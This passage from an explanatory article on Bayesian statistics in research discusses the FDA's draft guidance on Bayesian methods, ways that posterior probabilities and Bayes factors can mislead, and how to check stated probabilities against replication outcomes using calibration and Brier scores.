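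The draft does not bind companies or the FDA, and the agency does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The draft covers only drugs and biological products such as vaccines. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* points out that the FDA's centre for medical devices has used Bayesian methods for longer but has not adopted this guidance.

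### How these reports can mislead

Posterior probabilities can look more precise than they are. Software might give the second district a probability of 83.1%, but reasonable changes to the priors can move it anywhere between 35% and 98%, so the decimal place is meaningless. The calculation also assumes that the study has no serious flaws. Allowing for a 5% chance of a serious flaw, as in the earlier example, lowers the probability from 83% to 80%.

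Researchers can also choose priors to get the answer they want. Etz (2016), in *Understanding Bayes*, calculates how much someone could inflate a Bayes factor by choosing the prior for the size of an effect after seeing the data. With a normal prior centred on zero, the maximum for the second district's p = .005 is 11, compared with 4.9 for an honestly chosen prior. No such limit applies to the prior probability of the hypothesis, and raising that from 10% to 80% raises the district's final probability from 35% to 95%.

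Registering the prior probability in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it to fit the data, but researchers who are enthusiastic about a hypothesis can still register a high one. Reporting the Bayes factor separately is a better protection, because readers can then combine it with their own prior probability.

Cut-offs are likely to return in new forms, such as the line at 3 between "weak" and "moderate" Bayes factors. Mac Giolla and Ly discuss a paper in which 19 of 22 Bayes factors fell between 1/3 and 3 and so counted as weak. From a prior of 50%, a "weak" factor of 2.8 gives a probability of 74%, and a "moderate" factor of 3.58 gives 78%. The labels make two nearly identical results look different, just as "significant" and "not significant" do for p values of .049 and .051. A researcher who is only reporting evidence doesn't need a cut-off, unlike the FDA, which has to approve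 or reject a drug.

Readers may also commit the inverse probability fallacy by mistaking a Bayes factor for posterior odds. If they read a Bayes factor of 4.9 as odds of 4.9 to 1, they will believe that the app has an 83% probability of having an effect, however likely they thought an effect was beforehand.

Even experts write in ways that invite this mistake. Bayarri and colleagues set aside the prior odds when discussing the HIV vaccine, then conclude that the data indicate "odds of 4 : 1 or 5 : 1 in favor of H1". Those numbers are Bayes factors. Many scientists thought the vaccine had little chance of working, because neither of its two components had worked alone. Someone who gave it a 10% chance before the trial should have raised that to only about 31% afterward. *Diagnosing the Misuse of the Bayes Factor in Applied Research* (Tendeiro et al., 2024) also found misconceptions about Bayes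 factors in published psychology papers.

A paper can reduce the risk by reporting posterior probabilities from at least two priors, as the second district does, so that readers can see that the probability depends on the prior as well as the Bayes factor. It is unclear whether this works in practice. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people about p values, but there seems to be little experimental evidence on how readers understand a posterior probability stated with its assumptions.

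### Checking the probabilities against outcomes

Unlike a p value, a posterior probability predicts how often a hypothesis will turn out to be true, so other people can check it. If a journal publishes many findings with a stated probability of 80%, about 80% of them should be true. Statisticians call probabilities that pass this test well calibrated.

Nobody can look up which effects are real, so the check has to use replications. If a repeat study has 90% power, the earlier formula for replication rates turns the second district's 83% into a predicted success rate of

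0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.025 = 75%.

With a prior probability of 10%, the predicted success rate is only 33%. If researchers replicated 20 such findings, the first prior would predict about 15 successes and the second about 7, so even a small project could show which was closer. Smaller errors are harder to detect, and it would take several hundred replications to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 70%.

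The prediction markets described earlier failed a check of this kind, because their average price implied that 55% of the studies would replicate and only 39% did. A genetics project did better. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium searched the genome for links to common diseases. It assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 for each link and 50% power, and wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a claimed link was real. To get these odds, it needed a significance level of

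α = 0.5 × (1/100,000) / 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The consortium reported 21 links that met this standard. At odds of 10 to 1 in favour, about 19 of them should have been real, and Bayarri and colleagues report that virtually all have since replicated. The consortium also published posterior odds for each link, which ranged from 10 to 1 against to overwhelmingly in favour. These are more useful than a single figure for all 21, because other researchers can use them to decide which links to check first.

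If 40% of a field's findings replicate, someone who gives every finding a 40% chance will be perfectly calibrated but won't have distinguished good studies from bad ones. A Brier score rewards both calibration and telling good studies from bad. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the study replicates, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't.

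The score also discourages exaggeration. If a study has a true probability q of replicating and a researcher states x, the expected score is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x²,

which is lowest when x = q. A researcher who states 95% for findings that replicate 75% of the time will average 0.23, compared with 0.19 for one who states 75%. A journal that kept such scores would give its authors a reason not to choose flattering priors, although it would have to pay for the replications.
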